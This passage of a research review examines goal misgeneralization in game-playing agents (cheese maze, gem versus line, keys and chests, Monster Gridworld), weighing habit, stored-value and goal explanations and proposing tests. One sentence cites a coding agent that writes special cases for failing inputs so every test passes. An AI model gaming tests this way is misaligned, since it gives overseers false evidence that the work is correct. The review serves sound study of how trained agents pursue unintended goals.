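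Turner also looked for a way to influence the corner goal. He took the difference between the network's activations in a normal maze and in one altered to have a path to the extreme top right. Adding this "top-right vector" drew the agent to the corner, including in some mazes where it normally stops somewhere else. When he added it and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, the agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. If a single goal controlled the agent, it would be surprising that an experimenter could change these two influences almost independently.

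The evidence about the corner is weaker than the evidence about the cheese. Subtracting the top-right vector did not make the agent less likely to go to the corner, and Turner does not know why. The vector also comes from a change to the walls, so it may partly represent a path that isn't there. The agent sometimes goes to neither the cheese nor the corner. The team at first treated these cases as exceptions, but later decided the agent's goals must be richer than "get the cheese" and "go to the top right".

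Trim and Grayston considered whether the agent seeks the corner as a step on the way to the cheese. If so, it should turn towards the cheese once it reaches the corner. They put the mouse in the corner of a maze with a simple path to the cheese. It moved down with a probability of about 51 percent, and left, towards the cheese, with a probability of less than 10 percent. This is only one maze, but it suggests that the agent does not seek the corner merely as a means to the cheese.

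An explanation based on several context-dependent goals could, with enough goals and contexts, fit almost any behaviour. It is most useful when it predicts choices in advance, as the three distances do to some extent. Such an explanation also blurs the boundary between goal and habit. A goal that becomes active at the sight of nearby cheese, largely regardless of how far the agent must travel, starts like a stimulus-response habit but leads to a flexible search for a route. A person might want coffee only when passing a café, yet still be able to find the side entrance if the front door is locked. In the maze agent, a cue may similarly select the target, while a more goal-like process finds the way.

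### Direction signals near the output

A later investigation of the same network started with the last convolutional layer, just before the layers that choose an action. Many channels in that layer signal a direction. When the total activation of channel 121 is high, the agent goes up, and when that of channel 73 is high, it goes right.

In training mazes, these signals lead to the cheese. The researcher selected 25 × 25 mazes in which channel 73 was strongly active at the junction. When the cheese was in the top right region, it was to the right in 98 percent of them, and the agent went right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went right 98 percent of the time, but the cheese was to the right in only a third of the mazes. In nearly all the others, going right led to the corner.

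The final layers therefore respond to the signal in the same way in both settings. The error arises in earlier layers, where something activates the signal for the path to the corner. To check that the signals cause the behaviour, the researcher set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 smaller mazes. The cheese was in the bottom right of each maze, so moving up was usually a mistake. The agent found the cheese in 52 percent of the mazes with the channel set to zero, compared with 40 percent without the change.

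The signal in the "go up" channel already reflects the route to a particular place. This is more important than the fact that the channel represents an action rather than an outcome, which makes it sound like part of a habit. An agent with goals also has to turn them into actions, and we would expect to find this happening in the layer just before the output.

The researcher also made what he called a wild guess about where the corner signals came from. Early in training, the agent may have learned to go to the corner because the cheese was usually near it. It may then have begun to learn about the cheese itself, with training ending once it succeeded almost every time, before the older tendency had disappeared. If so, the corner goal would be left over from an earlier stage of learning, much like an outdated value estimate, even though the reward never changed. Copies of the network saved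 during training could test this. If the guess is right, early copies should go to the corner wherever the cheese is, and responses to the cheese should appear later.

### The yellow gem and the red line

In the cheese maze, the agent had to choose between an object and a place. Langosco and colleagues designed their other maze experiment so that location could not serve as a proxy. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared at random positions, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 102 trials, the agent went to the gem 89 percent of the time, excluding cases where it had to pass through the line to get there. Sampling error alone makes this figure uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way.

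The agent's choice was a mistake if the designers wanted lines, but not if they wanted yellow objects. The reward in training was for an object that was both yellow and a line, and it did not determine which feature mattered.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the agent often couldn't see both options. The game shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels before the network receives it, so an object in a large maze is at most a few pixels wide. In 100 levels they checked, lines vanished completely about half the time and gems about 20 percent of the time.

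This weakens the original result but probably does not fully account for it. Suppose the two objects vanish independently, and the agent goes to whichever it can see. It would see only the gem in 40 percent of levels, only the line in 10 percent, both in 40 percent, and neither in 10 percent. An agent that chose at random when it saw both or neither would reach the gem first in 40 + 20 + 5 = 65 percent of levels. An agent that always chose the gem when it saw both, and chose at random only when it saw neither, would reach the gem first in 85 percent, which is much closer to the observed 89.

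Vanishing objects may also have affected the cheese agent, since its frames have the same low resolution. If the cheese sometimes disappeared in training, heading for the top right would have been the sensible response. Some of the behavior that looks like a corner goal could therefore have started as a search for the cheese.

### Colour channels and random seeds

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version of the game to study the agent's preference. It had a small maze without dead ends, objects that were always visible, and pure colours. These changes cut training time per agent from about 40 hours to 40 minutes. They trained over 1,000 agents and tested them on more than 10 million episodes. A trained agent reached an object in about 4 steps, compared with 96 for random movement, so a loss of skill was easy to detect.

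The agents receive a picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow consists of full red, full green and no blue. On a black background, an agent can therefore find a yellow line through either the red or the green grid, and training gives it no reason to choose one over the other. At test, the choice matters:

| Object on a black background | Red grid | Green grid |
|---|---|---|
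| Yellow line (the training target) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

An agent that relies on the green grid would go to the yellow gem because it can hardly see the red line. To a human observer, it would seem to prefer colour to shape. If the line were green, the same agent would see both objects and might well choose the line, so it would seem to prefer shape.

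To test this idea, Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave 100 agents, which differed only in their random seeds, a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents divided roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. Those that preferred the green line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the idea predicts. This relationship accounted for 56 percent of the variation between agents.

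Shape explains part of the remaining variation for at least some agents. One agent preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, so it seemed to respond to both colour and shape. An experiment with 512 agents trained to reach a white line also suggests that shape matters. White is visible in all three grids. Only two of these agents stood out for not preferring a white line to a yellow one, which suggests that the others made some use of the blue grid. If only colour mattered, those others should have preferred a white gem to a yellow line, but only one of the 512 strongly preferred the gem while remaining highly capable.

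Agents trained on a red line against a black background could find it only through the red grid, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected them to generalize by shape. But when given a yellow line and a red gem, both fully visible in that grid, about half of the agents went for the line and about half for the gem, a result that remains unexplained.

### Mistaken recognition

The results with colour grids support mistaken recognition as a fourth explanation for agents that pursue the wrong thing. An agent may detect its target by a feature that also fits another object. Similarly, a traveller who takes the wrong black suitcase from an airport carousel is looking for the right thing but has identified it by too few features. The traveller isn't acting from a rigid habit, relying on an outdated estimate of what the suitcase is worth, or trying to get someone else's luggage.

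Mistaken recognition explains the cheese agent's behavior poorly, at least when the cheese is visible. The agent's network has channels that track the cheese's location even in unfamiliar parts of the maze, yet the agent still often goes to the corner, where nothing looks like cheese. Mistaken recognition explains the line agent much better, because the gem shares the feature that many of these agents seem to use to find the line.

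One could object that mistaken recognition is the same thing as a misgeneralized goal. If an agent goes to anything bright in the green grid, then reaching such things could be its goal. The traveller is different because they would put the wrong suitcase back after reading its name tag, which shows that they have an idea of the right suitcase apart from its colour. A frozen network without memory can't correct itself in this way, and it may have no representation of the line apart from the feature it uses to find it. In that case, the two descriptions predict the same behaviour in every maze.

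An agent that usually pursues a yellow line might go to a yellow gem because its network doesn't distinguish the two, or because its goal covers yellow objects in general. An experimenter could look for channels that track the yellow line, as Mini and colleagues did for the cheese, and then show the network a yellow gem. If the same channels respond to the gem in the same way, and no later layer distinguishes it from the line, the agent is treating the gem as its usual target. If the network does distinguish them, and replacing the gem's activations with those for a line doesn't change how strongly the agent pursues the object, that would be better evidence of a goal that covers yellow objects in general.

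## Keys and chests: collecting keys that open nothing

The end wall in CoinRun and the top right corner of the maze accompanied reward in training without helping to produce it. In keys and chests, however, the agent needs a key to open a chest, so an agent that collects too many keys is pursuing something that was useful in training. It may still pursue keys as a means of opening chests, or it may have come to pursue them for their own sake.

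Matthew Barnett came up with the game in September 2019, according to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Three months earlier, *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) had discussed mesa-optimization, in which a trained model itself searches for whatever scores well on some objective, and how that objective might differ from the training objective. Barnett wanted a simple game that would reveal such a difference. If keys were scarce in training and chests plentiful, the agent could concentrate on finding keys and would come across chests on the way. He expected an agent that had learned this to keep gathering keys when keys were plentiful and chests scarce, and to earn nothing.

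Mikulik, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, liked the proposal but doubted that collecting keys would be evidence of mesa-optimization if the agent's policy was very simple. Langosco and colleagues, who later built the game, say that their experiments neither demonstrate nor address mesa-optimization.

### What the trained agent did

Langosco and colleagues adapted Heist, a maze game from the same family as CoinRun. The agent picks up keys and opens chests by walking onto them, and unused keys go into an inventory. It was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before it opened the last chest.

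Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. One reader of the post by jbkjr and Langosco suggested "collect all the keys and then open all the chests" instead, and asked whether the agent does eventually open every chest. The answer matters because an agent that does so loses only time.

The training levels had fewer keys than chests, so in every fully successful episode the agent had to pick up all the keys before opening its last chest. It could hardly have learned any other order. The test levels were the first in which it could open the last chest while keys still lay in the maze.

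### Chasing the icons

The game displays the agent's inventory as key icons in the top right corner of the picture. The agent also occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect these icons instead of opening the remaining chests. The icons represent keys it already has, and it cannot pick them up.

This suggests that the look of a key attracts the agent, whether or not it can pick the key up. The network's convolutional layers make this error likely because they apply the same small filters to every part of the picture. A filter that responds to a key in a corridor also responds to a similar key icon in the corner, and later layers have to learn to discount that response. Training put some pressure on them to do so, since an icon appeared whenever the agent held a key. But the agent could then usually go to a nearby chest, and probably seldom held many keys at once. During the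 test the icons accumulate, and once the agent has collected every key in the maze, they are the only keys in view.

The agent's attempts to collect the icon of a key it already has are evidence against a goal of having as many keys as possible, because an agent with that goal would count the key as its own. They do not rule out a goal of getting keys. A cat that paws at a bird on a television screen may well be trying to catch a bird. Like the maze agent that went to an object of the right colour but the wrong shape, this agent may be pursuing its usual target and identifying it by too few features. Its persistence is weak evidence either way, since a frozen network without memory cannot change its behaviour in response to earlier failures.

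An experimenter could move the display to another corner to check whether the agent gets stuck because of the icons or the location. If the icons are the cause, the agent should get stuck in the new corner instead of at the top right. Hiding the icons would be a worse test, because a network without memory needs them to detect whether it is holding a key.

### What a surplus key costs

Chasing icons can cost the agent whole chests, but merely collecting the surplus keys first may cost it very little. Koch and colleagues note that it would lower the agent's discounted return, and an example shows by how much. Suppose each chest pays 1 and γ is 0.999, as in training. The agent stands in a corridor with two keys in its inventory and chests 5 and 12 steps to its right. Going straight to them gives a return of

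0.999⁵ + 0.999¹² ≈ 1.983

Some surplus keys lie 10 steps to the left. Fetching them first adds 20 steps before each chest:

0.999²⁵ + 0.999³² ≈ 1.944

The detour results in a 2 percent loss. By the same reasoning as for the star and the coin, the detour would be worthwhile for an agent that valued the surplus keys at just 0.04, or 4 percent of a chest's value.

In a training level, fetching the key would have been right, for example if the same corridor had a third chest 20 steps to the right and a single key 10 steps to the left.

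| Route | Return with two chests | Return with three chests |
|---|---|---|
| Open two chests and leave the key | 1.983 | 1.983 |
| Fetch the key, then open all the chests | 1.944 | 2.905 |
| Open two chests, fetch the key, open the third | Not possible | 2.921 |

With three chests, an agent that leaves the key behind loses about a third of the best return, while one that fetches it too early loses only 0.6 percent. Training on such levels would strongly reinforce collecting every key but hardly reinforce collecting them in the best order. A policy that collects all the keys early would be nearly optimal in training, and in this example it would still come within 2 percent of the best return at test.

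Surplus collecting is therefore weak evidence of a strong desire for keys, unless it makes the agent miss chests. If the episode ended after 30 steps, the detour would leave time for only one chest, and the return would fall by half, to 0.975. An agent that knowingly accepted this loss would have to value the surplus keys more than a chest. But an agent that can't see how many steps remain doesn't knowingly accept the loss, and may miss the chest only because it doesn't know that time is short.

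### Comparing rewards in training and at test

Langosco and colleagues report that the agent's reward was much lower in the many-key test levels than in training, but the two figures may not be comparable because the maximum possible reward may differ. An agent can open only as many chests as there are keys or chests, whichever is fewer. If a training level has 5 keys and 10 chests and a test level has 10 keys and 5 chests, the maximum is 5 in both. If the test level instead has 4 keys and 2 chests, which is the same ratio, the maximum falls to 2, and even a perfect player earns 60 percent less than in training. The paper gives the ratios but not the numbers of keys and chests.

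Chests are usually farther apart when they are scarce, so even an agent that ignored all surplus keys might reach the step limit more often at test than in training.

Barnett had proposed comparing the trained agent with two other programs on the same test levels, one that collects keys as efficiently as possible and one that opens chests as efficiently as possible. If the agent behaved more like the key collector, this would be better evidence of a misdirected goal than a drop in reward.

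### Three chests in every level

The version in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* avoids much of this difficulty. A mouse moves through a 13 × 13 grid where each square has a 25 percent chance of being a wall. Ordinary training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The mouse can therefore open at most three chests in either, and the episode ends when it has done so or after 128 steps. Walls sometimes cut off a key or a chest, so the mouse can't always open three.

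The discount factor is again 0.999, so within 128 steps delay alone can reduce the reward for a chest by at most 12 percent. If the return falls by more than that, the mouse must have left some chests unopened.

The network receives five grids of zeros and ones instead of a coloured picture. They show the walls, the mouse, the unopened chests, the uncollected keys and the inventory. Keys in the maze and keys in the inventory appear in separate grids, whereas in the original game they might look alike to the network. None of the grids shows how much time is left.

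Because the grids cover the whole maze, this version also tests a reader's prediction about Barnett's proposal. The reader expected the error mainly in agents that see only their immediate surroundings, since an agent with a full view could learn to go to the nearest key and then to the nearest chest, a policy that would work equally well at test. But mice trained on few or no levels with many keys still earned low returns at test while holding many keys. The error therefore requires neither a limited view nor icons that look like keys.

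To describe the mistaken goal, the researchers define a proxy reward of 1 − η for each key and η for each chest, where η is between 0 and 1. If η is 0.1, a key is worth 0.9 and a chest 0.1. The best policy under this reward would make long detours for keys but still open chests eventually. The researchers never trained an agent on this reward. They use it to explain which levels separate the two goals, but the separation is only approximate because collecting keys early is sometimes right under the true reward too. An agent that picks up two keys on the way to a group of chests opens the next chest slightly later, but it may open the following ones sooner by a larger margin.

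At test they used a simpler measure, the average number of keys in the mouse's inventory. Three chests require only three keys, so an average above three suggests that the mouse is collecting more than it needs. The average tended to be high where the true return was low, which supports the view that the mice were occupied with collecting keys and had not just lost their skills.

However, the mouse picks up every key it steps on, even if it was heading elsewhere. If a quarter of the squares in a 169-square grid are walls, about 127 are open, and 10 keys occupy about 8 percent of these. A mouse that crossed 40 different open squares at random would collect about three keys by accident. The fairest baseline is a mouse trained only on many-key levels, which should pick up surplus keys mainly when they lie in its path.

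### Which kinds of training prevented the error

The researchers compared ways of choosing the training levels. Domain randomization, the standard method, samples them from a fixed mix. The other methods search for levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible return and the agent's actual return. A mouse that wastes time on keys has high regret in many-key levels, so these methods should train it on those levels.

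One of them, robust prioritized level replay, stores high-regret levels and replays them. Another, ACCEL, also makes copies of the stored levels with a wall or an object moved. Both require the best possible return on each level. The researchers either estimated it from the highest return the agent had achieved on that level or calculated it exactly by trying all 21,600 relevant orders of collecting three keys and opening three chests.

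| Training method | Best possible return | Result in keys and chests |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | Not used | Error persists until about 10 percent of training levels have many keys |
| Level replay | Estimated | Does not choose many-key levels more often than the fixed mix |
| Level replay | Exact | Chooses many-key levels more often than the fixed mix |
| ACCEL | Estimated | Does worse than domain randomization |
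| ACCEL | Exact | Largely avoids the error at every nonzero share of many-key levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000 |

The estimate fails because it can't show that the agent usually does badly on a level until the agent has succeeded there. Suppose a mouse has never opened more than one chest in a certain many-key level where it could open three, and it opens one again. Ignoring discounting, its true regret is 2, but the estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, as if the mouse had nothing to learn from the level. The estimate is more accurate in levels with 10 chests, because lucky successes are more common there. The misleading estimates harmed ACCEL more than level replay, apparently because ACCEL has more freedom to build up a store of levels, so the estimates had more influence on that store.

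In another experiment, the researchers let ACCEL's edits change the numbers of keys and chests. ACCEL then filled its store with many-key levels, even when the original mix contained none. They also tried choosing the levels where the agent earned least, without accounting for how much it could have earned. Agents trained this way did not play competently even in ordinary levels, probably because the method favoured levels where the agent got no reward and so had nothing to learn from.

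The 10 percent threshold for domain randomization is higher than one might expect from CoinRun, where moving the coin in 2 percent of levels made a large difference. Part of the reason may be that the error has little effect on the return. If collecting a surplus key lowers the return by only 2 percent in a many-key level, and 2 percent of training levels are of this kind, the policy loses 0.04 percent of its return overall, which gives training little to correct. But this can't be the full explanation, because domain randomization also needed about 10 percent in the same study's maze with cheese in the corner, where an agent that ignores the cheese can lose the entire reward.

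Mice that trained only on many-key levels had the opposite problem and did poorly when keys were scarce. Perhaps they had learned to head for chests and rely on finding keys along the way. If so, each kind of training taught the mouse to look for whatever was scarce in its training levels, rather than to compare the number of keys it held with the number of chests left.

### When a means becomes an end

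Koch and colleagues list keys and chests under the heading "instrumental goals", meaning that keys are useful for obtaining the true reward. That leaves open whether the agent pursues keys for that reason or for their own sake, as someone who buys stamps to post letters may end up collecting them. The same question arises about another agent, which goes on collecting shields in Monster Gridworld.

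The collecting could be a reflex, in which seeing a key makes the agent approach it. The reflex would probably only select the target, while something more flexible finds the route, as may happen in the cheese agent. The icon error fits this well, because the agent keeps trying to reach a picture that no route leads to.

A stored value could also explain the collecting. In training, almost every key led to one more open chest, so a value of nearly 1 for picking up a key was correct. The CoinRun critic wrongly credited a wall that merely stood beside the coin, but keys did contribute to the reward as long as there was an unopened chest to use them on. Training always met this condition, so the network did not have to learn it. The Crafter critic did learn a condition of this kind, since its training included diamonds both with and without the pickaxe they require.

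Nobody appears to have measured whether the critic in keys and chests lowers its prediction for a key once the agent holds enough keys. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic only in CoinRun. As in CoinRun, the critic's failure to lower its prediction would affect the agent's choices only if the actor's own layers contained a similar estimate.

If the agent pursues keys for their own sake, it isn't mistaken about what they lead to. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it might have learned this goal partly because getting keys is a less sparse objective than opening chests but was still correlated with it in training. Every chest requires a key, so the agent picks up keys at least as often as it opens chests, and it does so earlier. But the same fact would also help explain how a reflex or a high stored value arose.

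A less interesting possibility is that the agent may pursue keys only as a means to chests and never have learned when to stop, because stopping at the right time made almost no difference to its reward. In the stamp example, this would be a person who buys a few too many stamps because they are cheap. This explanation fits how the agent gathers keys before the last chest, but not the icon error, which leaves chests unopened.

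### Tests that could tell these explanations apart

The simplest test is to remove all the chests. An agent that collects keys only to open chests then has no reason to collect them. But it has no reason to do anything else either, so it might collect them anyway. Experimenters should therefore compare how directly it walks to each key with and without chests in the maze. If it walks just as directly without chests, they make no difference to its pursuit of keys.

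Another test compares two copies of a level that differ only in the inventory. Each copy has one remaining chest and one key, at equal distances from the agent in opposite directions. The agent needs the key if its inventory is empty, but should go to the chest if it already holds three keys. If it fetches the key both times, its pursuit of keys does not depend on needing them. The version with five grids suits this test better than the original, where adding keys to the inventory also adds icons that might attract the agent. The experimenters would also have to check that the agent opens a lone chest when there is no key in the maze, since its training levels had many chests.

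Longer detours provide limited evidence because γ is so close to 1. Extending the detour from 20 steps to 200 increases the loss of discounted reward only from 2 to 18 percent. Putting the surplus keys behind a one-way door could make the loss much larger, because an agent that goes through can't return to the chests. Unlike a step limit, the door is visible in the maze, but the agent must have learned in training how such doors work.

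The most direct test of whether the agent treats keys as a means to open chests is to give it another way to open them. After the usual training, the agent would practise in levels without keys, where a crowbar opens any number of chests. The experimenters would then freeze its weights and place it in a maze containing keys and chests, with a crowbar already in its inventory. To ignore the keys, the agent would have to combine two things it had learned separately, as rats do in a devaluation experiment. The extra practice might weaken its pursuit of keys even when it has no crowbar, so the experimenters should check that it still collects them in ordinary levels.

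| Test | Reflex | Stored value | Keys pursued for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chests in the maze | Collects keys | Collects keys if the value ignores chests | Collects keys |
| Three keys held, one chest left | Fetches another key | Fetches another key if the value ignores the inventory | Fetches another key if it is worth the delay |
| Keys behind a one-way door | Goes through, whatever it loses | Goes through if the keys promise more reward than the chests | Goes through if it values the keys more than the chests |
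| Crowbar in the inventory | Collects keys | Collects keys if the value ignores the crowbar | Collects keys |
| Internal value of a key lowered | Collects keys | Stops | Collects keys |

If an agent ignored keys when it had no use for them, that would be good evidence that it pursues them as a means. If it kept collecting them in all of the first four tests, the door test would be the best way to identify a reflex. The experimenters could vary how many chests the agent loses by going through the door and how many keys it gains. A reflex triggered by the sight of a key should not depend on the number of chests lost, whereas an agent that weighs keys against chests should stay when it would lose enough chests.

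The experimenters cannot use the door to tell a stored value from the pursuit of keys for their own sake, because either would make the agent weigh keys against chests. To tell them apart, they would have to find a quantity in the actor's layers that predicts the reward a key will bring, and lower it. They could look for one by comparing the network's activity just before and just after the agent picks up a key, in levels where the key opens another chest and in levels where it opens nothing. A quantity that rises equally in both kinds of level could be an outdated value, but it could also just record that the agent has picked up a key. To check which it is, they could train a second agent in levels where some keys are a different colour and open nothing. A prediction of reward should rise only for the working keys, while a record of pick-ups should rise for both kinds.

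## Monster Gridworld: collecting shields after the monsters are gone

Levels in keys and chests have too many keys from the start, whereas in Monster Gridworld the agent needs shields at first and they become useless partway through the episode, once the monsters are gone. Shah and colleagues built the game on a 14 × 14 grid with five monsters, five shields and five apples. An apple earns 1 point. The monsters chase the agent, and it loses 1 point in a collision unless it holds a shield, in which case the collision removes both the monster and the shield. Picking up a shield earns no points. The agent can hold at most ten shields. It sees how many it has, and it sees the whole grid, so it can see when the monsters are gone.

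Each shield stops one monster, so the agent never needs more shields than there are monsters left. Once the last monster is gone, it should collect only apples. The game must replace collected shields, because some agents collect many more after using five to stop the five monsters.

### Training on short episodes

Shah and colleagues trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps and others on episodes of 100 or 200 steps. Agents trained on shorter episodes see less of the grid without monsters. If getting rid of all the monsters takes 50 steps, for example, agents in 25-step episodes never see a grid without them, while agents in 100-step episodes spend half their training time on one and agents in 200-step episodes spend three quarters.

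For each episode length, the researchers trained ten agents with different random seeds and dropped the best and the worst. They tested each of the remaining eight on 100 episodes of 200 steps.

The team designed the game to produce this failure. A team member describes from memory how they adjusted it, in a comment under the blog post *more examples of goal misgeneralization*. In an early version, the agent ran around the grid to avoid the monsters and ignored shields, so the team made the monsters faster than the agent. In another version, agents seemed to wander, perhaps because apples and shields were so close together that planning a route helped little. The experiment therefore shows that short training episodes can cause the error, but not how often it would arise in a game not designed to produce it.

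### A partial switch to apples

Once the monsters were gone, the agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than the others, though they did not ignore apples. On their video page, Shah and colleagues describe an agent that "doesn't switch completely" to apples and continues to collect many extra shields. Its behaviour lies between pursuing the intended goal and the extreme error of always going for shields.

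Once the monsters were gone, the agents trained on longer episodes almost entirely stopped seeking shields, picking them up at about the rate of an agent that moves at random.

Random movement is a rough baseline for accidental pick-ups. With five shields on 196 squares, an agent that kept entering new squares would step on a shield about every 39 steps without looking for any. An agent that moves at random should find fewer, because it often returns to squares it has just cleared. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used a better baseline in their small maze. They made one of two objects invisible and found that an agent heading for the visible one still stepped on the other about 20 percent of the time. Experimenters could likewise hide the shields from the 25-step agents on a grid without monsters, and the fall in pick-ups would measure how many shields the agents had sought out.

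### What the longer-trained agents add

The same type of network can learn to make its shield-collecting depend on monsters, so neither the architecture nor an irresistible appeal of shields explains why the 25-step agents keep collecting them after the monsters are gone. Frozen weights do not explain it either, because the agents' input changes when the monsters disappear, and the longer-trained agents respond to that change without any new learning.

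This does not show that the longer-trained agents treat shields as a means of protection. In training, they met many grids without monsters, where walking to a shield wasted time they could have spent on apples. They could have learned to fetch shields when monsters are in view and apples when there are none. That rule would produce the right behaviour in both situations even if the agents had not learned that shields protect them from monsters.

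The comparison also doesn't show which feature of short episodes caused the error. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) make the general point that comparing a machine with a copy that lacks a certain history can show that the history caused a change, but not which part of it did. Longer episodes brought more empty grids, but they also gave the agents larger stocks of shields and more time when a shield could be useful.

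One could test the effect of monster-free grids separately from that of episode length by keeping all training episodes at 25 steps and starting some of them without monsters. If this removed the error, a lack of experience with monster-free grids would be enough to explain it. If the error remained, episode length would matter in some other way.

Schulz and Scheuber also separate ability, what a machine can do when the situation calls for it, from disposition, what it does when its abilities are intact. The 25-step agents may collect fewer apples partly because they are worse at reaching them. This could be tested on a grid containing only apples. If the 25-step agents gathered apples there as fast as the longer-trained agents, the difference would have to come from what they do when shields are present.

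### Why an agent might switch only partly

A habit could produce the intermediate behaviour if monsters had become part of its trigger. In 25-step training, the agent nearly always saw shields and monsters together. Once the monsters are gone, the scene looks less like those seen in training, so the response could weaken without stopping. Similarly, a dog that barks at a postman in uniform may bark less when he comes in ordinary clothes.

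An outdated value could also explain why the agent keeps collecting shields. A shield never earned points, so any value the agent attached to it came from the collisions it prevented. Suppose the agent still values a shield at half an apple and can collect an apple every eight steps. A detour then gives up an eighth of an apple per step, so by the agent's estimate a shield is worth fetching if the detour is shorter than four steps. The agent would pick up nearby shields and leave distant ones. Anyone counting the pick-ups would see a partial switch to apples, even though the agent's estimate of a shield's value had not changed.

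The same calculation applies to an agent that values shields for their own sake, each half as much as an apple. Shah and colleagues describe the mistaken goal as collecting apples and shields in a summary of their examples, but elsewhere as always preferring shields to apples. The observed behaviour fits the first description better, because an agent that always preferred shields would leave almost all the apples.

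Alternatively, the agent may want only apples and collect shields as a precaution. Its short training episodes gave it little opportunity to learn that monsters do not come back once they are gone. If it predicts that they will return, keeping a stock of shields is sensible, and its mistake is in the prediction, not the goal.

### A goal or an average

The average number of shields and apples collected is not enough to tell whether these agents prefer shields, because different behaviors can produce the same average. For example, eight agents might start with no shields on a grid without monsters and collect an average of ten shields and ten apples each. All eight might go to whichever object is nearest. Four might collect 20 shields and no apples while the other four collect 20 apples and no shields. Or all eight might collect shields until they hold the maximum of ten, then collect only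 apples. "The agents prefer shields" is false in the first case, true of half the agents in the second, and true in the third only until their inventories are full.

*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for studying the behaviour of AI systems as well as their scores, gives a similar example from programming. One agent fixes the cause of a bug, and another writes special cases for the inputs that failed. Both pass every test, but we expect them to behave differently on new inputs.

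Agents trained with different seeds may differ, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek found with their maze agents. For Monster Gridworld, researchers should therefore report each agent separately, including the best and the worst, because an unusual preference could explain an unusual score.

Researchers should also break down each agent's choices by situation. A preference for shields that holds at every distance, and however many shields the agent already has, would be a good reason to say it has a goal. If the preference appeared only in certain situations, we would have to name them, and "prefers shields" would be a loose summary of several tendencies.

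### Starting without monsters

In the published test, the monsters are usually gone only late in the episode, when the agent already has some shields. Agents trained on 25-step episodes also never went past step 25 in training, which could matter if they have a memory. *V-MPO* (2019), which introduced the training algorithm that Shah and colleagues used for their CoinRun agents, describes networks with a memory that also receives the previous action and reward. The reward would not help such an agent notice that shields had become useless, since picking one up never earned any reward.

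Experimenters can remove these complications by starting an episode with no monsters and no shields in the agent's inventory. If a 25-step agent collects shields during the first 25 steps, neither a long episode nor an existing stock can be the reason. Experimenters could also replace every monster that disappears, so that five remain for all 200 steps. If the agent's behaviour still changed after step 25, the length of the episode would be affecting it.

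### Filling the inventory and bringing back a monster

Researchers can learn more by varying the number of shields held and the number of monsters independently. With one monster on the grid, an agent needs only one shield. With no monsters, shields are useless. If the agent already holds ten shields, picking up another doesn't increase its stock.

| Situation | Rule: approach any shield | Rule: approach shields if a monster is visible | Aim: have enough protection for the monsters present | Aim: hold as many shields as possible |
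|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monster, no shields held | Fetches a shield | Fetches a shield | Fetches a shield | Fetches a shield |
| One monster, one shield held | Fetches a shield | Fetches a shield | Ignores shields | Fetches a shield |
| No monsters, no shields held | Fetches a shield | Ignores shields | Ignores shields | Fetches a shield |
| No monsters, ten shields held | Fetches a shield | Ignores shields | Ignores shields | Ignores shields |

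The second row is the best test of the longer-trained agents. Fetching a second shield would suggest that they respond to the sight of a monster, while ignoring it would suggest that they compare what they have with what they need. Experimenters could set up this test by waiting until the grid is empty, setting the inventory to one, and bringing back a monster far enough away that the agent has time to fetch a shield. Monsters sometimes move twice in one step, so one that is 12 squares away needs at least six steps to arrive, long enough for the agent to reach a shield three steps away on the other side.

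The full-inventory case in the last row distinguishes an agent that wants to hold shields from one that approaches them whatever the result. It also tests the precaution explanation, because an agent that expects monsters to return gains nothing from a shield it cannot keep. The published recordings may already include such cases, since an agent loses no shields once the monsters are gone and must eventually reach the limit if it keeps collecting them.

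However, an agent can respond to the limit only if it has learned that it exists, and 25-step training episodes are probably too short for the agent to collect ten shields. Experimenters could start the agent with nine or ten shields in some episodes. With only five monsters, this would also teach the agent to ignore shields it doesn't need, which is what the test is supposed to measure. Those episodes should therefore have more than ten monsters, so that the agent has a use for every shield it can hold.

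### One apple against one shield

To measure how strongly a shield attracts an agent, experimenters could put one apple and one shield on an empty grid and vary the distance to each. An agent that always goes to the nearer object treats the two alike. If an agent passes up an adjacent apple to reach a shield ten steps away, that supports the description "always prefers shields to apples". An agent that takes a shield only when the apple is much farther away has a weak preference for apples. As in the choice test for CoinRun, experimenters should also swap the objects' positions.

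In a related design, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked a language model to walk to a goal square in a grid described in text. The instructions explained what keys and doors do. In grids with a key but no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs, where we would expect about half if it had no preference.

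The model collected the key more often when doing so took no extra steps, which suggests a weak attraction, although the grids differed in other ways too. Monster Gridworld could use the same layout, with two equally short paths to an apple and a shield on one of them. Lengthening the shield's path one step at a time would show how many extra steps the agent will take for a shield. The experimenters should also run the same grid without the object, as Arghal and colleagues did, to check whether the agent favours that path anyway.

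Nobody appears to have published these tests on Monster Gridworld agents, but running them would take little computing power. *jaxgmg*, an open-source collection of games for studying goal misgeneralization, includes a similar game called Monster World. On a laptop, it runs about 597,000 steps per second on a 13 × 13 grid with random moves. The 160,000 steps in 800 test episodes would therefore take under a second, though choosing moves with a trained network would take longer. The collection's training program does not yet support this game, so researchers would first have to train the agents.

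### What the critic predicts for a shield

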